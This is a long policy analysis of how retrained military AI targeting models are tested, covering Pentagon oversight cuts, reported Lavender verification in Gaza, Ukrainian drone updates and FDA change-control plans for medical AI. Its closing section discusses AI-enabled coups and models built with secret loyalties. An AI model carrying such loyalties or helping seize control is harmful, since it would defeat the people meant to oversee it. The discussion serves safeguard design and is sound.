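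Some members of Congress suspect that this could happen anyway. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions about the office. In one, they asked how the office would measure its performance, including in duties that automation and AI might supplement (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

There is a good argument for automation even without the cuts. If 20 of the 173 listed programs retrained a model every week, they would produce 1,040 versions a year, and the office could not have arranged a field test for each one even with 126 civilians. But it could check the 20 release gates, keep the independent test images away from developers, and test a random tenth of the versions, or about two a week. Software would do most of the testing and counting. The office would need fairly few people, but they would have to know enough about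 the enemy's equipment to notice what a gate had left out. The action officers said the office was short of such people.

### The missing reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg story, Henninger ordered the removal, and readers now need a military access card to see the reports. Most of what the public knows about the F-35's software faults comes from these reports.

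According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defense official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, since many harmless facts can be revealing when combined. But it is a better reason to leave some details out of future reports than to hide old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. The protection was also incomplete. POGO found that on August 17 the files were still on the same site for anyone who had the addresses, and the group has since published its own copies.

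The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress, and POGO argues that another statute requires the department to publish it. If future reports remain available only to people with an access card, outsiders will find it much harder to learn whether the office tested a retrained targeting model.

### The waiver board and the 30-day rule

While the test office was shrinking, the department was trying to adopt AI faster. Its January 2026 AI strategy created the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. This limit protects tests of major new weapons much better than it protects checks on a retrained model.

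| Requirement | Source | Open to a waiver by the board? |
|---|---|---|
| Director's approval of a major program's operational test plan | Statute | No |
| Operational test of a major weapon before full production | Statute | No |
| Testing of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after a change | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently yes |
| Independent test dataset that developers never see | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently yes |
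| Plan for regression testing after retraining | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently yes |

A commander who wanted a new version quickly could ask the board to waive these rules, though the board may never use that power for weapons.

The strategy also requires the department to deploy the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. It left the method to later guidance, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The rule covers general-purpose models such as Claude, not the small recognisers aboard drones, but Central Command has used Claude to rank targets. Thirty days might be enough to run an automated comparison if the test cases already existed, but it would rarely be enough to plan, run and analyse a field test with operators.

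President Trump's national security memorandum of June 5, 2026 repeated the 30-day requirement and called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of its four pillars was assurance, meaning confidence that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. The memorandum ordered officials to submit standard test methods, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not make any office responsible for assurance or direct any money to that work. The test office would have been an obvious choice, but it had just lost most of its staff.

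Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its old barriers to speed, and that generative models change too often for a single test before deployment. But they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 it increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. They add that haste may be self-defeating, because operators will stop using a model once it has failed in ways nobody warned them about.

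### Was the office slow and duplicative?

Supporters of the cuts can point out that the armed services already have large test organisations. DOT&E reviews their plans and writes a second assessment of the same weapon, often from the same data. The Pentagon said the order would return the office to the oversight role Congress intended and show more trust in the services. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office adds value but "is burdensome", that its scope had expanded over the years, and that scaling it back "might make some sense".

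Delay also carries military risk. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that a soldier may be safer with an imperfect weapon now than with a well-tested one after the battle. That is plausible for a munition whose current model cannot recognize caged tanks, but less so if the new version also mistakes more ambulances for military vehicles, since the people in the ambulances bear that risk without benefiting.

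William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, gave the critics' main reply, which is that program managers and manufacturers may not admit that a test was inadequate, and the services' own test centres may lack the influence to get a fault fixed. "You need to keep people honest," LaPlante said. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, put it more harshly, saying, "No testers, no failures." On this view, the second assessment is useful because someone else writes it, just as an independent test dataset is useful because developers have not seen it.

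Neither side has shown how much time the office's reviews added. The F-35's delays came largely from faulty software, a simulator that was not ready and a poorly equipped laboratory, and cutting reviewers would not have fixed these problems. GAO found in December 2025 that the department's test policies often failed to bring testers in early, which supports the case for reform. But early involvement takes more of the testers' time, so the finding is a weak reason to reduce their number.

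A former senior defense official quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* thought the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services would still test it. The official thought a change to testing standards would be more concerning. The May 2025 order did not appear to change those standards, but eight months later the department created a board that can waive many of them.

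## Wartime checks in Gaza and Ukraine

In wartime, the people who need a targeting model's output often check the model themselves. Israeli intelligence officers reportedly checked a sample of names from Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants, before the army adopted the system's lists on a large scale. Ukrainian drone crews find out whether a new model works by flying it against Russian forces. Neither group has the independence that American law requires of the Pentagon's test office.

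### How officers reportedly checked Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. By their account, the Lavender system was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

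At first, officers used the scores only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found the system 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. For suspected junior militants, they reportedly checked only that the target was a man, for instance by listening to his voice. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target.

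The sample tested the model, but its result also replaced most of the checking of individual targets. An estimate of likely civilian deaths still preceded each strike, but nobody had to confirm that a particular man was a militant, because the system was usually right.

### The denial and the later evidence

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denies using AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and says its directives require analysts to verify every target independently.

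The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. According to Abraham, who obtained the slides, the officer described a tool that rates people by their similarity to known militants, with staff setting the threshold for an attack. The officer also insisted that people make the final decision. Both sides could be partly right about verification, since a directive may require a full examination that officers under pressure do not carry out.

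Abraham's sources do not entirely agree. In the full text, which Transcend reposted, one officer claims that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If so, it ended at about the time the army reportedly approved the lists for general use. Another officer says the list of people under tracking grew to tens of thousands some weeks later.

Later investigations broadly support this account. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) reported that Israel adopted flawed methods of finding targets and routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. Country News reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to select or vet targets. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed but said its methods were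 lawful. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The evidence for the 90 percent figure still comes mainly from anonymous officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

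### What a sample of several hundred can show

If officers check n people drawn at random and find 90 percent of them correctly marked, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). Abraham does not give the exact sample size, so the table uses three possible sizes. The last column shows each range applied to a list of 37,000.

| People checked | Measured accuracy | Likely range | People wrongly marked, of 37,000 |
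|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 90% | 86.6–93.4% | 2,400–5,000 |
| 500 | 90% | 87.4–92.6% | 2,700–4,700 |
| 900 | 90% | 88.0–92.0% | 3,000–4,400 |

The sample was therefore large enough to give a useful average. Checking three times as many people would still have shown that the list contained thousands of errors. According to Abraham's sources, the army knew about the errors and accepted them.

The 90 percent figure measures precision. It can't show how many militants the system missed, because the sample included only people Lavender had marked. The choice of measure also affects how serious the errors look. An error rate of 10 percent means that 3,700 people on the list were not militants, but an official could also accurately say that the system wrongly marked only about 1 in 600 of Gaza's residents.

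A few hundred cases are also too few to reliably estimate error rates for small groups. Suppose 2 percent of the marked people had recently acquired somebody else's phone. A sample of 500 would include about ten of them. If four of the ten were wrongly marked, the true error rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The officers would have had good reason to check such people more carefully, but no reliable estimate of how often Lavender marked them wrongly.

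### What counted as correct

The legal article *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Roughly, a force must settle which kinds of people it may lawfully attack, decide whether a given person is one of them, and confirm that it has found the right person in the right place. The reported sample mainly tested classification, the second stage.

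Even that result depends on the definition of a militant. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so people with some affiliation to Hamas included police officers and civil defence workers. In its own statement, the Israeli military describes lawful targets more narrowly, as members of an organised armed group and people who directly take part in hostilities. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data.

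If the officers who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct answer. Suppose they checked 500 people and approved 450, of whom 50 were police or civil defence workers with no military role. Accuracy would be 90 percent by the loose definition and 80 percent by the strict one. Which definition they used is unclear. B. took the other 10 percent to be people outside the military wing, which suggests the strict one, but Abraham describes the check as measuring affiliation with Hamas, which suggests the loose one.

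The people who judged the answers worked for the intelligence services that needed the targets. They probably used much the same surveillance records as the system. If a record wrongly linked a phone to a militant, both Lavender and the officer checking it could have made the same mistake.

The test largely missed errors of location. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. An officer who confirmed that the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas would have recorded a success, even though the bomb would hit another man's home. Testing Lavender's classifications also could not have prevented a case in which officers knew that a target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., when he had moved and two other families were inside.

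### When the threshold moved

B. told Abraham that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Officers were under constant pressure from their superiors to supply more targets. At times they also broadened the definition of a Hamas operative, and the system then returned more police and civil defence workers.

Lowering a model's threshold changes none of its parameters but can reduce its precision considerably, because the newly flagged people have lower confidence scores than those flagged before. In this hypothetical case, officers measure precision at the original threshold and then lower the threshold.

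| | Original threshold | Added by the lower threshold | Whole list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People marked | 20,000 | 17,000 | 37,000 |
| Militants | 18,000 | 10,200 | 28,200 |
| Others | 2,000 | 6,800 | 8,800 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% | 76% |

The officers would still remember the system as 90 percent accurate, even though nearly a quarter of the people on the list were not militants. For testing purposes, a changed threshold, a changed definition or a new source of data should count as a new version, just like a retrained model. The war also changed the data. It displaced almost the entire population, which made intelligence databases and the software that located homes less reliable.

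Abraham reports no second sample after any of these changes. Another check would have been feasible. If an analyst needed an hour per person, 30 analysts could have checked 300 people in a ten-hour day, and a sample of that size would have clearly shown a fall from 90 to 76 percent. Software could have enforced the rule by withholding all names below the tested threshold until someone entered the result of a new sample.

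The army also couldn't learn much from the strikes. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence had checked after an attack whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. According to the investigation's later part, on Transcend, the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time. Officers often didn't know whether they had killed the intended man, let alone whether he had been a militant.

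Some of the officers defended the method. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," one told Abraham. At an hour per person, 100 analysts working ten-hour days would have needed 37 days to examine the whole list. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a reasonable point about grief and judgement, and the older manual process must have made errors too, although no error rate is public. But the shortage of analysts was only a problem because the army had decided to treat every junior member as a target for bombing at home, when it could have attacked fewer people.

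### Who accepts a drone model in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and over 200 companies make drones with AI, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. With many of these products, an operator picks the target on a video screen, and the software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, when jamming may cut the radio link. Others recognise targets themselves, sometimes while searching an area without an operator's help.

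Codification is the state's formal approval, which admits a product to the military's supply system. Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI solutions for FPV drones codified its products* describes the process for TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The company first obtained a joint test certificate from the National Defense University. Once the module was codified, the state procurement agency could buy it, and so could any military units that needed this approval first. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said the process had taken a lot of time.

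Soldiers may use a weapon long before Ukraine's defence ministry codifies it. Troops had flown the UD-10 attack drone at the front since 2024, but the ministry codified it only in August 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian UD-10 drone system codified for armed forces use* (2025). Codification confirmed, among other things, a top speed of 149 kilometres per hour. Retraining a drone's recognition model doesn't change its top speed, but it may change its error rate on ambulances. This matters for drones such as the Chief-1, which has automatic recognition and fires shotgun shells. The ministry has codified it too, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Chief-1 drone system approved for AFU use*.

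Crews can install a software update for TFL-1 in minutes, according to UNITED24 Media. It is unclear whether an update needs a new certificate, but a slow certification process would be hard to combine with such quick updates. The maker therefore probably decides when a version is ready, and the front-line unit probably accepts it by installing it and continuing to order the product. RBC-Ukraine reports one case of a unit accepting the product itself, in which ten successful launches led to an order for 30 more modules.

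Ukraine also has institutions for trying out weapons before large orders. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes Brave1, a state-backed cluster that funds weapons and helps to codify them, and Test in Ukraine, a program for trying them in combat. Both can screen a new product, but they may not check later versions of a product that has already passed.

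### What hit rates can show

In the trial that RBC-Ukraine describes, the first ten TFL-1 launches all hit their targets, including some where terrain blocked the radio signal. Another unit, the Nemesis brigade, used the module between Zaporizhzhia and Pokrovske, and a pilot reported that roughly half of the first 20 strikes there succeeded.

Chance is a poor explanation for this difference. If both groups of launches had been equally likely to succeed, the probability that all ten failures would be among the brigade's 20 strikes would be about 0.6 percent. The units may have faced different jamming, weather or targets, or used different definitions of success. An engineer quoted in the same account said that soldiers on foot were especially hard to recognize reliably without advanced optics. A new version could therefore appear worse because a unit had started targeting infantry instead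 of trucks.

Small regressions are hard to detect even when conditions stay the same. If an update lowered the hit rate from 50 to 40 percent, developers would need about 300 strikes with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The 100 modules that the Nemesis brigade bought would be too few, because each is lost when its drone explodes. But RBC-Ukraine reports that about 20 brigades use TFL-1, so 15 strikes with each version from each brigade would be enough, provided that they all recorded the software version and counted hits the same way.

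Makers' figures also need careful reading. Azhnyuk claims in TechUkraine's *The Algorithm of Victory* that TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times as effective for 10 percent more cost. The resulting hit rate depends on the starting one, so doubling could mean a rise from 20 to 40 percent or from 45 to 90 percent. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones* gives 80 percent as the stated accuracy of the company's module in detecting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine. The range varies from 50 to 1,000 metres with the weather, so accuracy at one distance may be a poor guide to accuracy at another.

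### What combat reveals and what it hides

Combat tests some things better than any stored set of images. The enemy's camouflage, decoys and jamming are real and current. The drone flies with its actual battery, camera and computer, and its operator is as tired and rushed as usual. If an update makes drones lose track of their targets, crews will notice within days and have every reason to complain, and the maker can't easily convince them that they are wrong.

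Developers also receive large amounts of video from crews. Drone video feeds into DELTA, the military's battle-management system. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights train its target-detection networks. The ministry says DELTA records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day.

A collection of recorded hits is still a biased sample of a model's answers, as a drone searching an area for military vehicles illustrates.

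| What happens | What developers are likely to learn |
|---|---|
| The drone hits a tank | A hit, often with video |
| The drone loses its target and crashes | A failure, though jamming, the battery or the model could be the cause |
| The drone flies past a camouflaged tank | Nothing, unless someone finds the tank later |
| The drone hits an ambulance that the model took for an army truck | Possibly a hit on a truck |

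The missing cases include some of the most important errors. A drone without a radio link cannot transmit its last seconds of video, so another drone has to watch the strike. Even with good video, a crew that wrongly believes it hit an army truck will report hitting one, and the false report may enter the next training set as a correct label.

Rare errors may also not occur while anyone is watching. If an update caused the ambulance regression, a unit whose drones observed 50 ambulances in a month would still have a 13 percent chance of seeing no such mistake. If the mistake does occur on a drone that attacks by itself, the unit discovers the regression only after the drone has hit an ambulance.

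### Battlefield data for testing

Two state platforms could allow some of this discovery to happen before deployment. Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on Palantir software, started with visual and thermal images of aerial targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says companies can use it to train, test and validate their models. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* adds that the images vary by weather, time of day and sensor. A developer could therefore discover that a new version recognises Shaheds well at noon but badly in fog.

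The second platform, Avengers Labs, opened to Ukrainian defence companies in 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA. In September, Britain became the first foreign government to gain access for its companies. Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reports that the British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay.

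These restrictions protect soldiers and would also suit an independent test. During the delay, the ministry holds recent frames that outside developers have never seen. It could run each submitted version on them and return only a pass or a fail. But its announcement of Avengers Labs describes a training platform, with no common test or pass mark.

The ministry lists the collection's contents as tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets. If the collection has few labelled ambulances, buses or farm vehicles, a company can use it to measure how many tanks a new version misses but not how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks. Many of the five million frames come from the same flights, so they provide far fewer than five million separate observations.

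The ministry reports that a system trained on this data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets. It doesn't give a false alarm rate or explain how it counted the targets that the system missed. Without a false alarm rate, readers can't tell how many of the system's detections are correct. If the system finds 70 of 100 targets and raises 10 false alarms, 88 percent of its detections are correct, but if it raises 700 false alarms, only 9 percent are.

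### Analysts and crews as testers

Ukrainian crews have a great advantage over the Israeli officers who reportedly checked Lavender, because they see many of their failures. They also have a strong interest in a working model, since a weapon that misses puts them in danger. The officers faced a daily demand for targets and, once the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants, had little way of discovering a wrong one. But the crews are busy fighting, the officers had more names to process, and neither job rewards anyone for finding a civilian whom the model has mistaken for an enemy.

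The 20-second check on Lavender's targets shows how little a human check can add. It would have passed every civilian man whom the system had wrongly marked. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." An automated rule that held back any target whose phone had recently changed hands would have addressed what B. considered the most common mistake, and would have worked the same way on every target. The rule would still have needed reliable phone records and people to decide what counted as evidence of a change.

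For a Ukrainian drone, a regression test on stored images would be more likely than months of hit reports to reveal the ambulance fault. It would be worse than hit reports for testing against a decoy that Russian troops first used yesterday, because crews may be the first to see it. A program could combine the two methods by adding combat failures to the stored images, but someone outside the unit would also have to review a sample of the reported hits, since some may be unrecognised mistakes.

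## Medical devices that may be retrained under a plan approved in advance

American makers of medical devices can settle their checks on retrained models in advance, whereas forces in Gaza and Ukraine worked theirs out during the fighting. In what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a predetermined change control plan, a maker writes down how it intends to retrain a device's model and what each new version must achieve. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it approves both, the maker can release new versions that follow the plan without applying again. Under continuous authorization, the Pentagon also approves a process in advance, but that approval covers security, while the medical plan covers how well the device works.

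### What the law allows

A maker normally needs the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes consistent with an approved plan. The exception, now in *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, covers all kinds of devices, not only those with AI.

The device must be safe and effective even if the company makes none of the planned changes. The company therefore can't get a faulty model approved by promising to fix it through retraining. FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the company to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended.

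Another clause prevents gradual drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company claiming equivalence must compare its device with the version of the older device that FDA reviewed, not a version since retrained under a plan.

Officials stressed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, that plans are voluntary. But a maker that has a plan must follow it. If the maker releases a significant change that departs from the plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

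### The three parts of a plan

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 version, which describes them in detail. Both versions are recommendations, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

| Part | What the maker sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often updates will come, and whether all devices or only some will get them |
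| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect and label data, retrain the model, test it and release it |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the tests keep the risks down |

FDA wants the first part to list only a few specific changes, all within the device's original intended use. In one hypothetical example, a maker of software that analyses skin lesions can extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet a stated specification, but using a thermal camera would require a new application. The plan can allow software to install updates without human action, though FDA suggests that makers set firm limits on what these updates can change.

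The protocol should keep test data away from the developers, and those data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing it with the original guards against gradual drift, as does the weapons directive's comparison with the originally approved weapon.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) uses the same three parts and calls for pass marks that are quantitative, statistically sound and suited to the risk. It leaves each country to decide whether to accept such plans.

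### A new X-ray machine, from trigger to release

Another of FDA's hypothetical devices looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays and marks suspicious images so that a radiologist can read them first. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and to work with additional X-ray machines. With some invented details, an update might go like this:

1. Trigger: hospitals start buying a new X-ray machine, and the maker collects 3,000 images from it, the number at which the plan calls for retraining.
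2. Separation: images from four hospitals go to the developers. Images from two others, including 200 that show misplaced tubes, go into a test set that the developers can't open.
3. Reference answers: three radiologists read each test image without seeing the model's answer, and a fourth settles disagreements.
4. Retraining: engineers change only those parts of the model that the plan allows them to change.
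5. Testing: software runs the original, current and new versions on images from the older machines, and the new version on images from the new one.
6. Decision: the maker releases the new version if it meets every pass mark, and otherwise keeps the current one in use.

Suppose the plan sets a pass mark for recall, the share of misplaced tubes that the model finds. On the new machine, the lower end of the 95 percent range for recall must be at least 85 percent. The first retrained version finds 176 of the 200 misplaced tubes, or 88 percent. Its range is 83.5 to 92.5 percent, so it fails.

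With 460 misplaced tubes in the test set, the same score would have barely passed. But the maker can't simply add images now, because a company that kept adding them until its model passed would eventually approve a bad one. FDA therefore asks makers to explain in the plan how they will choose the size of the test set.

The plan should state that the maker will record such a failure and not release the change. However, the maker may run the test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a software fault that cropped the test images. This exception is sensible, but the maker does the investigating, and a company with a launch date has a reason to find such a cause. The guidance sets no limit on the number of attempts, although it includes a question about how makers will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

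In this case the model was not good enough, so the engineers collect more training images, retrain it, and test the next version on 200 new images of misplaced tubes. It finds 184, or 92 percent, with a range of 88.2 to 95.8 percent, and does no worse than the original on the older machines. The maker records the change, updates the instructions, tells the hospitals, and releases the new version without FDA review.

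FDA's examples also show how easily an update can fall outside a plan. If the maker used the same X-rays to train the model to recognise a collapsed lung, it would need a new application, even if the model did this just as accurately. In an example about ventilator settings, the plan lists the change, but the maker needs a new application only because it has to establish the right answers by a different method.

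### How many devices have plans

Most makers of AI devices have not used this option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7 percent) had a plan, including 15 in radiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025.

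The 28 makers had permission to retrain, but the count doesn't show how many have done so. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original. The maker also had to check that the retrained version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

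We could learn little from one successful update about how often retrained devices harm patients or how often makers have to withdraw an update. Without those figures, the medical scheme is stronger evidence that a regulator can write workable rules for retraining than that those rules keep people safe.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the test data were representative. Of the 168 public summaries, only 77 reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. The FDA recommends that makers consider these groups, but a reader of the other 91 summaries can't tell whether they did.

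### The people a plan relies on

FDA reviews the plan before any later version of the model exists. Its reviewers can ask for changes, and if problems remain they can authorise the device without the plan. Most changes to an approved plan need another application, so a maker can't quietly lower a pass mark its model keeps missing.

Clinicians often supply the reference answers. FDA asks how many there are, what their qualifications are, what information they see and how the maker resolves their disagreements. It also asks whether the clinicians tend to make the same mistakes as the model, because the test would miss those errors, just as it would if a labelling model shared the tested model's faults.

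FDA approves the plan once, but the manufacturer's staff remain responsible for each release. The quality rules in force when FDA wrote its 2024 guidance required companies to review and approve design changes and record the approvals, and FDA described the rules due to replace them in 2026 as substantially similar. Where software installs updates by itself, the company's approval presumably covers a range of possible versions. The Pentagon's rules have no equivalent arrangement for retrained models.

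After release, monitoring under the plan relies on people to notice harm and report it, so it doesn't work if a hospital never tells the maker that the software missed a tube. FDA asks how makers will link harmful events to particular updates, how they will track misdiagnoses too minor to count as such events, and when they would return devices to an earlier version.

### From hospitals to the battlefield

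The medical scheme assumes that a maker can predict most of the changes it will need. X-ray machines have published specifications, and diseases don't change their appearance to deceive a particular model, but an enemy may. A plan for the loitering munition could cover new armour, paint or netting on vehicles already on its target list, so it would cover the caged tanks even if nobody had predicted cages. Civilian vans carrying ammunition would be a new kind of target and need a full review, like the collapsed lung. The list would also give officials a clearer test than the directive's, which is whether a weapon "substantially" differs.

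Secrecy is a problem for only part of the scheme. The FDA recommends public summaries of the planned changes, test methods and pass marks, without trade secrets. An army has the same reason as a mine-hunting navy to hide its detection rates, but publishing the maximum allowed error rate on ambulances would reveal much less. A government could publish that limit and the names of the offices that approve plans. Cleared officials outside the program could read the rest.

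Reference answers are easier to get in a hospital, where doctors can take another X-ray or examine the tube directly. Analysts identifying vehicles from the air often have no such check, and under pressure they might start accepting less certain identifications. The rule from the ventilator example would help, because a change in how analysts establish the right answers would take the new version outside its plan. It would also have applied when Israeli officers reportedly widened their definition of a Hamas operative.

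Hospitals are also more likely than military forces to discover mistakes. The feeding tube software only changes the order in which radiologists read the images, so they will usually find a tube it missed, though perhaps too late. A military force may never learn that it hit an ambulance. The survivors may have no way to report the error, and whoever receives a report may have an interest in disbelieving it. FDA consulted a committee of patients about AI devices in 2020, but civilians in a war zone have no comparable say in how many mistakes a targeting model may make.

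The most important difference is the regulator. FDA doesn't buy or sell the devices it reviews, and it can keep them off the market. The Pentagon's test office is the closest military equivalent, but it belongs to the department that buys and uses the weapons, and it can't veto their production. FDA's authority over changes also comes from a statute. If a targeting plan were based only on a Pentagon directive, the department's waiver board could apparently set it aside. Congress could prevent this by giving the test office a power like FDA's to approve plans.

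In one respect the military rules are better. A medical maker normally runs the tests itself and has to keep the test images from its own developers. The Pentagon's manual gives the independent dataset to testers outside the development team. A plan for the munition should keep that arrangement and could take most of its other terms from medicine:

| Term of the plan | Possible rule for the munition |
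|---|---|
| Changes covered | New armour, paint or netting on vehicles already on the target list |
| Changes not covered | New kinds of target, new sensors, or attacks on targets that no operator has selected |
| Reference answers | Two analysts agree, using a close-range image or an inspected wreck |
| Test | Independent testers compare the new version with the approved original and the current one, with a separate limit for ambulances |
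| Failure | The current version stays in use, and only the testers can allow a repeat |
| Release | A named official signs, and operators learn what has changed |
| Monitoring | Every engagement record includes the model's version number |
| Return to an earlier version | Required if confirmed errors on protected vehicles exceed a set number |

These rules would suit small recognisers better than the language models that now help to rank targets. Medical regulators have not settled how to handle such models either. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices and monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

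A failed test would also be worse for a force than for a hospital. Under this plan, testers would reject the retrained munition because of its errors on ambulances, and troops would have to keep a version that can't recognise caged tanks. In the hospital, radiologists would read the new machine's X-rays in the usual order until a better version was ready. Commanders would therefore press for exceptions much harder than doctors do. The plan would have to specify who could grant an exception, how long it would last, and what limits would apply, such as a ban on using the new version near hospitals.

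## Testers as a limit on the misuse of automated force

Pass marks, independent test images and change plans protect against mistakes by a force that is trying to use its weapons lawfully. But a leader could turn automated weapons on the public or use them to seize power. If people must approve every new version of those weapons, they might be able to obstruct such misuse.

### Soldiers who can refuse an order

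Even a dictator needs other people's help to use force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly reduce human influence over society, describes two ways this dependence restrains governments. Security forces can overthrow a government, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the people they come from. They can also refuse particular orders. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several South Korean commanders did this during the 2024 constitutional crisis and probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

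In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint. A leader with enough capable machines would no longer need soldiers to cooperate. The leader might openly insist on systems that obey him alone, or somebody might give a system a secret loyalty. Under the definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally made it to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who operate or audit it.

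*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions foreign enemies and people at the companies that build the systems as possible plotters, along with heads of state. It points out that a cyberattack on an automated army is especially tempting because the attacker can gain control of the weapons, not just disable them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy military AI from several providers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They also want auditors to check it for secret loyalties, and governments to require such safeguards in their contracts. A leader would then have to get weapons past buyers, auditors and testers, even if no soldiers were left to refuse orders.

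However, a tester is in a different position from a soldier. The South Korean commanders knew what they had been ordered to do and to whom. A tester approves a version weeks or months before anyone gives such an order, and may see only images of vehicles and a table of error rates.

### Competence and legitimacy

Regression tests of a targeting model measure competence, such as whether a munition's model finds a tank and leaves an ambulance alone. Establishing legitimacy, meaning whose orders the system follows and against whom, takes a different test. A model that never confuses an ambulance with a tank would still be dangerous if a leader used it against army units that had refused to join a coup, and more dangerous because it is accurate.

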